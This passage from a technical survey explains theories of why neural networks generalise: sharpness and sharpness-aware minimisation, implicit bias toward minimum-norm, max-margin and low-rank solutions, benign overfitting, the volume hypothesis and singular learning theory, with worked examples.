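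Defenders of flatness can reply that the scaling SGD arrives at is not arbitrary, so sharpness might still be informative about the networks that training produces. They can also measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. If we change $u$ to $u(1+a)$ and $v$ to $v(1+b)$ at a minimum of the two-weight loss, the loss rises to about $\tfrac12(a+b)^2$. The largest curvature with respect to $a$ and $b$ is 2 at every minimum, so rescaling no longer affects it.

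Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such scale-invariant measures on modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They concluded that even these are not good indicators of generalisation. Flatter networks did generalise better within some narrow groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one particular combination of data augmentations. The relationship disappeared when they compared all the models together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers even within groups. It also depended on the data, the type of model and whether training started from random or pretrained weights. We would expect a more consistent relationship if flatness were the main cause of good generalisation.

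A more direct test is to make training seek flatness and see whether the network improves. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by replacing the training loss with the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so SAM first moves a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient. It then computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, which roughly doubles the computation per step. At a minimum, the highest loss within distance $\rho$ is about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the sharpness. With $\rho=0.1$ in the two-weight network, this is about 0.01 at $(1,1)$ and 0.046 at $(3,\tfrac13)$, so SAM favours the flatter minimum even though the two networks make identical predictions.

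Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved test accuracy on several image datasets, but this doesn't show that flatness was responsible. Away from a minimum, the loss that SAM lowers is approximately $L+\rho\|\nabla L\|$, so SAM also penalises large gradients and changes the whole course of training. Geiping and colleagues found that SAM produced no significant gain in their full-batch experiments.

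## Simplified models in which the selected solution is known

When many settings of the weights fit the training data, the algorithm determines which one training reaches. Researchers call this implicit bias, because no term in the training loss specifies it. In a few simplified models, they can prove which solution gradient descent selects. It may be the one with the smallest norm, the one with the largest margin, or one with low rank. The smallest-norm result explains how a model can fit noisy labels and still predict well. It is still unclear whether training minimises any such quantity in real networks.

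### The smallest solution in linear regression

A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w\cdot x$. Suppose the only training example has input $(1,2)$ and label 5. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fit it, including $(5,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-5,5)$. With penalty $\tfrac12(w_1+2w_2-5)^2$, the gradient is

$$(w_1+2w_2-5)\,(1,2),$$

which is always a multiple of the input. Gradient descent from zero can therefore only move along the line through $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the error, so the weights go from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,1)$, then $(0.75,1.5)$, and converge to $(1,2)$. This solution has length 2.24, compared with 5 for $(5,0)$, and no other solution is shorter.

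The same argument works for any number of examples. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs, linearly independent and fewer than the weights, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. Every gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so weights that start at zero always have the form $X^\top\alpha$. If they also fit the data, they must be

$$\hat w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y .$$

Any other solution is $\hat w+v$ with $Xv=0$. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, and so to $\hat w$, which is a weighted sum of those inputs. Therefore $\|\hat w+v\|^2=\|\hat w\|^2+\|v\|^2$, and $\hat w$ is the solution with the smallest norm. Mini-batch gradients are also weighted sums of inputs, so SGD reaches the same solution as full-batch training.

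But gradient descent finds the solution nearest to where it starts, so from $(4,0)$ it goes to $(4.2,\,0.4)$. Liu and colleagues' networks similarly moved only a short way from their bad starting weights.

The selected solution also depends on how the model is parameterised. Suppose we write $w_1=u_1^2$ and $w_2=u_2^2$ and train $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead. Each weight now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so once one weight is larger, the gap between them widens. From $w=(0.01,\,0.01)$, gradient descent with very small steps reaches about $(0.16,\,2.42)$, which is close to $(0,\,2.5)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The data and algorithm are the same, and the model is still linear in its input, but gradient descent now ends near a sparse solution.

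### Double descent

The smallest-norm rule can explain why adding weights sometimes first harms a model and then helps it. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, the $p$ input values are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The noise adds an expected squared error on new examples of

$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p-1}\;\;(p<n-1)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n-1}\;\;(p>n+1).$$

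For $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, this gives the following values. The last column is the expected share of the true weights' squared length that the fitted weights recover.

| Number of weights | Error added by label noise | Signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 100% |
| 90 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 91% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The error peaks where the number of weights is close to the number of examples. At that point only one solution fits the data, and it often needs very large weights to fit the noise. With more weights there are many solutions, and gradient descent finds one with small weights. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, and researchers soon reported it in deep networks too.

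However, the last column shows that a falling noise error is not enough for good predictions. With 10,000 equally important weights, the noise has little effect mainly because the model predicts almost nothing.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances in the principal directions. Set aside the first $k$ directions, where $k$ is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant multiple of $n\lambda_{k+1}$. If $k$ is small compared with $n$, the error added by noise is, up to constant factors,

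$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn+\frac{n}{R_k}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

$R_k$ is an effective count of the remaining directions, and equals their number if they all have the same variance. The error is small if there are few important directions and far more unimportant directions than examples. Recovering the signal also requires the total variance to be small compared with $n\lambda_1$.

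Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, whose inputs have variance 1 in 10 directions and 0.0001 in another 100,000. Then $k=10$, $R_k=100{,}000$, and the expression in brackets is $0.01+0.01=0.02$. The model uses the 100,000 low-variance directions to fit the noise in each label. These directions hardly affect predictions on new inputs, because the inputs vary so little along them. The model still recovers about 99% of the signal in the high-variance directions.

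Conditions like these are fairly restrictive. Bartlett and colleagues found that in an infinite-dimensional space with fixed variances $\lambda_k=k^{-a}$ times a power of a logarithm, overfitting is benign only if $a$ is exactly 1 and the logarithmic factor makes the sum of the variances barely finite. Overfitting is benign much more often when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that even then we should not generally expect benign overfitting. If the linear model is not well specified, for example because the average label is not a linear function of the input, the smallest-norm solution generally does not approach the best linear predictor as data accumulates.

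Bartlett and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover neural networks either. Very wide networks in the kernel limit are linear in their weights, but their features lack the independence that the proof requires. Zhang and colleagues' networks also fell short of the ideal, because their test error rose steadily as more training labels were corrupted. Some of that rise was unavoidable, since corrupted labels contain less information.

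### Rules and exceptions

Sometimes a model should memorise labels that fit no pattern. English has a rule for forming past tenses, but a speaker also has to know that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) turns this into a solvable problem. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training labels follow a linear rule, and the rest are random. The learner isn't told which are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels it has seen.

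To the learner, this is the same as ordinary label noise, but the scoring is different. A linear model cannot do well on both tasks, because weights that match the rule get half of the random labels wrong. Kernel models, which behave like infinitely wide networks with fixed hidden features, can do better. For two inputs with normalised inner product $\rho$, a kernel in this setting behaves like

$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2 .$$

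The linear part learns the rule. Two different random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $\rho^2$ is close to 0 between them, but it is 1 between an input and itself. The non-linear part can therefore correct the output on one training example while barely changing it on other random inputs, much as the minor directions do in Bartlett and colleagues' model.

Farné and colleagues calculated the errors for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 2.2 examples per input dimension. The best possible method would get the rule wrong on 20.08% of new inputs. A kernel based on ReLU units reached 20.31% with its best regularisation, and could fit the random labels nearly perfectly while keeping its error on the rule low. A kernel based on a smooth, S-shaped activation reached 20.68%, but could not do both well at once. Its non-linear part makes up about 9% of $\mu_1^2+\mu_\star^2$, compared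 with 27% for ReLU.

Spare capacity is therefore not enough, because the kernel must also divide it suitably between the two tasks. In experiments on a CIFAR-10 version of the problem, Farné and colleagues found that fixed kernels still had to trade one task against the other, whereas the features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced the conflict. Their theory does not explain how training produces such features.

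### The largest margin in classification

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which for labels $y=\pm1$ is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, the weights grow forever under this penalty, so gradient descent has no smallest-norm solution to converge to. Only the direction of the weights affects the predicted classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with a small enough step size, from any starting point,

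$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\text{ for all }i .$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of $\hat w$ gives the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

This happens because each example affects the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. If $y\,w\cdot x$ is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary.

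Convergence to this direction is very slow. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance from the limiting direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Larger weights make a network more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct answers, so a rising held-out loss does not necessarily mean more mistakes.

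Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks for which multiplying all the weights by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks with $L$ layers have this property if they have no added constants (the $b_j$ in the first section). Lyu and Li studied the normalised margin,

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\min_i\frac{y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

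They proved that a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. In a network, unlike in a linear classifier, points other than the maximum can satisfy these conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee the largest possible margin.

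A larger normalised margin also does not necessarily mean a better function. The two-weight network $uvx$, trained to classify $x=1$ as positive, has normalised margin $\bar\gamma=uv/(u^2+v^2)$. Training from $(u,v)=(2,\,0.5)$ raises the margin from 0.24 towards its maximum of 0.5 as the weights become more equal, but does not change how the network classifies any input. Soudry and colleagues note that it is generally unclear how a preference among weights translates into a preference among functions, and that in non-linear networks many solutions can share the largest margin.

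For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only infinitely small steps. It also requires perfect training accuracy, so it doesn't apply to ordinary language-model training. The selected solution can also depend on the optimiser, since Adam converged to a different direction from gradient descent in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues on a small linear problem.

### One component at a time

Deep linear networks have a preference for low rank. Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which responds to one direction of the input and produces one direction of output. The singular values are the strengths of the components, and the rank is the number of components with non-zero strength. Suppose the labels come from a target matrix $M$, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and a two-layer linear network starts with small weights aligned with the target's components. With very small steps,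 the network's strength $a$ in a component whose target strength is $s$ follows

$$\dot a=2a(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a(0)}-1\right)e^{-2st}} .$$

While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$, so stronger components are learned first. If two components have target strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, then at $t=2$ the network has learned the first almost completely, but the second has reached only 0.05, so the network is close to rank 1. The second is not half learned until $t=3.5$. In a one-layer model, by contrast, $\dot a=s-a$ and the two components approach their targets together.

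Between these transitions the loss hardly changes, because the network is near a saddle where it has learned the strong components but not the weak ones. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle learning. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, greater depth, stronger batch noise and weight decay strengthen the preference. They add that this preference may help generalisation, because a network learns the signal before the noise if the signal consists of a few strong components and the noise of many weak ones.

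*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds gradient noise to this analysis, using the diffusion approximation to SGD. Without label noise, the gradient noise affecting a component is greatest partway through learning it (at $a=s/2$ in a two-layer network) and vanishes once $a=s$. In the paper's experiments, SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent, but usually more slowly. The simulated diffusion predicted the order well but the timing badly. In one comparison, it learned every component in 30 units of time, while SGD took 200.

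Corlouer and colleagues conclude that noise does not fundamentally change the learning process in these networks. But their theory assumes fresh data at every step, which makes $M$ the only linear function with the lowest possible loss. The theory therefore cannot show whether noise would favour one function over another when several fit the data. There is evidence that noise can do this in other models. Pesme and colleagues, whom Corlouer and colleagues cite, proved in 2021 that noise leads to sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks, which resemble the squared-weight model above.

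### A case where no norm is minimised

To test what deep linear networks prefer when several functions fit, theorists use matrix completion, in which the network sees some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent with small steps and small starting weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a simple case in which gradient descent does not minimise any norm at all. The training data fixes three entries of a two-by-two matrix:

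$$\begin{pmatrix} z & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every norm is large when $z$ is large, and common ones such as the nuclear norm are smallest at $z=0$. Every solution has determinant $-1$, whatever $z$ is. But with infinitely small steps and suitably balanced layers, the determinant of the network's matrix never changes sign, and random starting weights make it positive half the time. When it is positive, the matrix's current entries $z$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ must keep $zd$ greater than $bc$. As training pushes $b$ and $c$ towards 1 and $d$ towards 0, $z$ has to grow without limit, reaching at least about 100 by the time $d$ is 0.01.

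Every norm therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. The smaller singular value also goes to zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1. Razin and Cohen concluded that low rank describes the preference better than any norm does. If the known 0 is replaced by a small number $\epsilon$, training still drives $z$ to at least the order of $1/\epsilon$, so the example doesn't depend on that entry being exactly zero. Their proof that the loss goes to zero covers only two layers and a particular starting point, but in their experiments the loss also approached zero in deeper networks.

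They also ran experiments with tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. Factorising a tensor corresponds to training a certain type of non-linear network, and gradient descent again tended to find low-rank solutions. This supports their suggestion that some notion of rank might explain generalisation more widely, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of rank for the function a transformer computes.

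### The search for a measure of complexity

A general theory of implicit bias would identify a measure of complexity that training keeps low, and show that functions with low complexity generalise on natural data. Results from the solvable models suggest that any such measure must depend on more than the learned function. Writing the weights in terms of squared parameters changed the solution that training selected in linear regression, and replacing gradient descent with Adam changed the selected classifier. The starting point affects the solution when training uses squared error, but not the limiting direction of a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. If the measure has to change with every such choice, it may do little more than redescribe what training did. Simon and colleagues write that each non-linear model captures only part of the learning process, and that no unified framework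 has emerged.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) divided the space of inputs into cells around the training examples and bounded the error on new inputs by three terms. The terms measure how well the training examples represent their cells, how well the network fits the examples, and how much its output varies within each cell. They proved that this variation can shrink during training if the network is approximately homogeneous and training stays near weights that fit the data for long enough. This could explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later.

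The proof uses explicit weight decay, so it does not isolate the implicit bias of gradient descent. It also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. The cells are a problem for images because, with 3,072 input values and only 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, most new images are far from any training image. The first term in the bound could therefore be large even for a network that generalises well.

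## Whether most networks that fit the data also generalise

Explanations based on step size, gradient noise and implicit bias all attribute good generalisation to how SGD searches. According to the volume hypothesis, the search matters much less, because among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise occupy far more volume than those that do not. Almost any method of finding a fit would then find a good one. A short counting argument proves this when the correct function takes up enough of weight space. But in experiments with few training examples, SGD does much better than choosing at random among the weight settings that fit, and in some models the hypothesis provably fails as the network gets wider.

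### Guess and check

The most direct test is to choose the weights at random instead of training them. Guess and check draws all the weights from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and redraws them until the network labels every training example correctly. The result is a random sample from all the networks that fit. The procedure uses no gradients, so if this network generalises, the reason must lie in the architecture, the prior and the data.

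Sampling random networks until one fits the training data is practical only for tiny training sets. With two classes, random labelling gets 32 examples right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it would succeed once in $10^{50{,}000}$ attempts. Random networks don't label quite at random, but the number of attempts needed still rises steeply with the number of examples.

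### The counting argument

Suppose a target function labels every example correctly, and the networks that compute it make up a share $p$ of the prior volume. These networks fit any training set, so the share of networks that fit is always at least $p$.

A network with population error $\epsilon$ or more labels $n$ independent examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. Averaged over training sets, such bad networks therefore contribute at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$ to the volume that fits. Dividing by $p$ gives

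$$\text{average share of bad networks among those that fit}\;\le\;\frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p}.$$

The right-hand side becomes small once $\epsilon$ is a little above $\ln(1/p)/n$. If $p=2^{-1000}$ and $n=50{,}000$, that threshold is $693/50{,}000$, or about 1.4%. The number of weights matters only through its effect on $p$.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, reach the same conclusion by treating guess and check as a choice from a list. It takes $1/p$ draws on average to hit the target function, so the procedure in effect picks from about $1/p$ functions, all drawn before anyone looks at the data. In classical theory, the number of examples needed to choose safely from a list grows with the logarithm of its length. They proved that for $p<\tfrac12$ and $\delta<\tfrac15$, the error is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$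 whenever

$$n>\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the guaranteed error in the example is 1.42%. If we replace the 3 with a 6, then for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, bad networks make up less than a fraction $\delta$ of the volume of networks that fit the data. The error in the example is then 1.45%.

The argument is useful only if there are many more examples than $\ln(1/p)$, as these values of $\ln(1/p)/n$ show.

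| Share of volume computing the target | 16 examples | 600 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 43% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| $2^{-100}$ | no guarantee | 12% | 0.14% |
| $2^{-1000}$ | no guarantee | no guarantee | 1.4% |

### Why a simple function can have a large share

A share of $2^{-1000}$ is tiny, but surprisingly large for a network with a million weights. It can be that large because many weight settings compute the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of bits, where the computer ignores everything after an end marker. If all strings have 1,000 bits, a program that takes 50 bits, including the marker, can be followed by any of $2^{950}$ endings. Its share of all strings is therefore $2^{-50}$, and would be the same if the strings were a million bits long. Short programs would have no such advantage if each program had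 exactly one string.

In a network, redundancy comes from hidden units that have no effect. Take one hidden layer with $d$ units and $d_0$ inputs, and let every weight take one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. Suppose a smaller network with $d^*$ hidden units, called the teacher, computes the target. The larger network computes it too if $d^*$ of its units copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything, so

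$$p\ge Q^{-(d_0d^*+d)} .$$

A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 units and four possible values per weight can copy a teacher of 5 units by fixing only 1,500 of its 101,000 weights. The share of weight settings that match the teacher is therefore at least $2^{-3000}$, and with 50,000 examples the bound on the error is about 4.2%. If every weight had to be exactly right, the same formula would give 280%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

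In deeper networks, each copied unit must also receive no input from the unneeded units in the layer below, so the number of fixed weights grows with the teacher's width times the larger network's width. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that giving each unit an adjustable scale factor removes the need to fix most of these weights, because setting one scale factor to zero switches off a whole unit.

The theorem requires a small teacher that makes no mistakes, and nobody knows whether one exists for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match ResNet-18's 30% error on ImageNet only if the teacher had no more than an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet-18, or about 241,000 weights in all. They point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits. They also extended the theorem to imperfect teachers,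 but the number of examples needed then grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the architecture alone cannot determine whether generalising networks have more volume, because whether a network generalises also depends on the target. With random labels, for example, the networks that fit are on average no better than chance on new examples, however much volume they have. Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is more fundamental, meaning that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. If the target is also simple, the volume hypothesis follows.

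### Experiments with a few dozen images

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and tested it with guess and check on LeNet, an early image network, with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. Bad solutions existed, since the same network could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Yet guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

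In that comparison, Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar normalised losses. They normalised the weights before computing the loss because a ReLU network that already classifies the training images correctly can lower its cross-entropy just by scaling up its weights. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have a relatively high loss.

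Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues had also initialised SGD poorly, drawing each starting weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, which makes the network's outputs very large. With outputs this large, the cross-entropy and its gradient are almost zero as soon as SGD classifies every training image correctly, so training stops with some images still close to the decision boundary. The standard method draws smaller weights, scaled to the size of each layer. The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant does not change the predicted class.

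Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets by SGD and 2,000 by guess and check to separate the digits 0 and 7, using the same 16 training images. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change. They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already fitted all the training images, but SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. Networks as good as SGD's must therefore be a small minority of those that fit the training data, at least with 16 examples.

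The gap grew as Peleg and Hein widened the networks. SGD's accuracy improved, while guess and check's accuracy and its chance of fitting the training images stayed about the same. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check improved with width at a given normalised loss. But they normalised by the product of the layers' weight norms, which is hard to compare between networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein normalised by how steeply the network's output changes with its input, accuracy at a given loss fell with width. Their main comparison avoids this problem because it uses average accuracy, which doesn't depend on normalising the loss.

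Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and the benefit of width to SGD. They found similar patterns in fully connected networks and small ResNets, but their training sets were so small that the harm from depth may not carry over to ordinary training.

### More training data

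These experiments tested the volume hypothesis with few training examples, where the counting argument gives its weakest guarantees. With 16 examples, it guarantees nothing useful unless the target takes up an enormous share of the volume. Guess and check is impossible with hundreds of examples, so Pakman and colleagues estimated the volumes using a method physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy.

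Their networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, so volume is simply a number of weight settings. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The Wang–Landau algorithm starts with the same estimate of $g$ everywhere and takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move to accuracies $(A',Q')$ with probability

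$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

and after every step it multiplies its estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor $f>1$. Pairs that the walk visits often become less attractive, so it spreads out to rarer ones. Once it has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces $f$ with its square root and continues. As $f$ approaches 1, the estimates settle at the right relative sizes.

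Pakman and colleagues ran this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Among settings that fit every training image, $g$ peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network picked at random from them would almost certainly have about that accuracy. SGD's advantage over such a network generally shrank as the training set grew, in all three architectures they tried.

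This could explain why Peleg and Hein's results differ from those of Yang and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments Pakman and colleagues describe. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and estimated volumes with techniques from molecular simulation. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume generalised at least as well as carefully tuned SGD, although in one example this no longer held once the network was wide enough. The trend with training set size matches what the counting argument implies. But 600 images are only 1% of MNIST's training set, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

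### Where width hurts and depth helps

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the volume hypothesis can fail completely in matrix factorisation, where a deep linear network has to recover a matrix from partial information, as in Razin and Cohen's example. They showed that guess and check does no better than chance as the layers become infinitely wide, but generalises perfectly as the number of layers goes to infinity.

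A two-by-two matrix of ones with one entry hidden is enough to see why. In a two-layer linear network with $k$ hidden units, each entry of the product is

$$W_{ij}=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{h=1}^{k}a_{ih}\,b_{hj},$$

where the $a$'s and $b$'s are independent, normally distributed weights. If $k=1$, the matrix has rank 1, so $W_{22}=W_{12}W_{21}/W_{11}$. Any network that fits the three visible ones must then have a hidden entry of 1. For larger $k$, each entry is a sum of many independent terms. The entries are uncorrelated, and as $k$ grows they approach independent normal variables. Fitting the visible entries then provides no information about the hidden one, which is as random as it was before the network saw any data.

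Increasing depth has the opposite effect. Every random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them together compounds these differences. The product's largest singular value becomes much larger than the rest, so the product is close to rank 1 and the visible entries again determine the hidden one. This helps only if the target is also close to rank 1. Gradient descent from small starting weights already favours low rank, so it can succeed at widths where guess and check fails.

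A theorem about ReLU networks points the other way. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered networks of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded interval. They proved that if a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can compute the target to within a small tolerance, then a random network that fits $n$ examples is wrong by more than the tolerance on a fraction of new inputs of at most about

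$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. A bound that treated every weight as equally important would have roughly $W^2$ in place of $wW$.

Buzaglo and colleagues' proof for deep networks cannot give this result, because it requires some weights to be exactly zero, which has probability zero when weights are continuous. A deep lift avoids this problem by embedding the small network in the large one in a way that lets every weight vary. The copied weights can vary slightly around their original values. The $W-w$ spare units in each layer get strongly negative biases and very small incoming weights from the copied units, so their ReLUs always output zero. Any weight leaving a spare unit is then multiplied by zero and can take any value in the interval. With $w=10$ and $W=1{,}000$, this applies to 99% of the weights between two hidden layers. The volume of all these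 lifts is a lower bound on the volume that fits the data, and this bound replaces $p$ in the counting argument.

The copied weights have more room when the small network is less sensitive to changes in them. In general, this sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth, which is where the factor $d$ comes from. Madhow and Wang show that some deep networks are much less sensitive than this and so have a better bound.

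The result also covers wrong labels. If an adversary changes $m$ of the $n$ training labels by a limited amount, the random network must fit the changed labels, and the bound becomes about $W(wD+m)d/n$. The proof adds units to the small network that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted example and change nothing elsewhere. This shows that some networks fit the noise without much harm, and that these networks have enough volume to matter. But when a constant fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound cannot go below about $W\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, even 1% of wrong labels makes the bound vacuous for a network of width 100.

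The two sets of theorems are compatible because they treat width and data differently. Alexander and colleagues fix the training data and let the width go to infinity. Madhow and Wang's bound is proportional to the width, so with $n$ fixed it eventually exceeds 1 and no longer limits the error. It guarantees good generalisation only if $n$ is large compared with $wdWD$. Their bound also gets worse with depth, but because it is only an upper limit, it does not contradict a case where greater depth lowers the error.

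Matrix factorisation may also exaggerate how much width harms generalisation. In the infinitely wide matrix model, the visible entries are independent of the hidden one, but in an image classifier with random weights, the outputs for two similar images remain correlated however wide the layers are. Fitting one image therefore still affects the prediction for the other. This probably explains why guess and check kept its accuracy in Peleg and Hein's wider networks instead of falling to chance.

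### Singular learning theory

The counting argument considers only whether a network fits the data. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, also accounts for how well it fits. The theory assumes a Bayesian learner, which gives each weight setting $\theta$ a probability proportional to its prior density times $e^{-nL(\theta)}$. If $L$ is the cross-entropy, this is Bayes' rule applied to $n$ examples.

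The probability that the learner assigns to the region around a minimum $\theta^*$ depends on the loss there and on how much volume has nearly the same loss. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $L(\theta^*)+c$. For small $c$, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. The factor $e^{-nc}$ suppresses weights whose excess loss is much more than $1/n$, so the region's total is about $e^{-nL(\theta^*)}$ times $V(1/n)$. Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

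$$F\approx nL(\theta^*)+\lambda\ln n ,$$

and the learner prefers regions where $F$ is low.

If a minimum of a network with $N$ weights has positive curvature in every direction, the weights can move a distance proportional to $\sqrt c$ in each direction, so $\lambda=N/2$. Minima of real networks are usually singular, meaning that some directions have zero curvature, and $\lambda$ is then smaller. Suppose a weight is written as $w=u^2$, as in the sparse regression model of the previous section. Then $w$ is within 0.0001 of zero for $u$ in an interval of length 0.02, but within 0.0001 of 1 only for $u$ in two intervals with a total length of 0.0002. With squared error, the learning coefficients are $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$ respectively. A zero weight therefore has much more volume around it than a nonzero one, so the Bayesian learner favours sparse solutions.

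The formula also predicts when the learner will favour a more complex solution. If one solution's $\lambda$ is greater than another's by 100, its loss must be lower by at least $100\ln n/n$ to compensate. This is 0.09 with 10,000 examples, but only 0.0014 with a million. Watanabe also proved that, under suitable conditions, the expected loss of Bayesian predictions on new examples exceeds the lowest possible by about $\lambda/n$, which has the same form as $\ln(1/p)/n$ in the counting argument.

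Computing $\lambda$ exactly is feasible only for simple models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that Lau and colleagues introduced a local version in 2024, which researchers can estimate around a trained network's weights, and that it has proved useful for measuring the complexity of networks and their parts. Estimating it requires many passes of noisy training near those weights.

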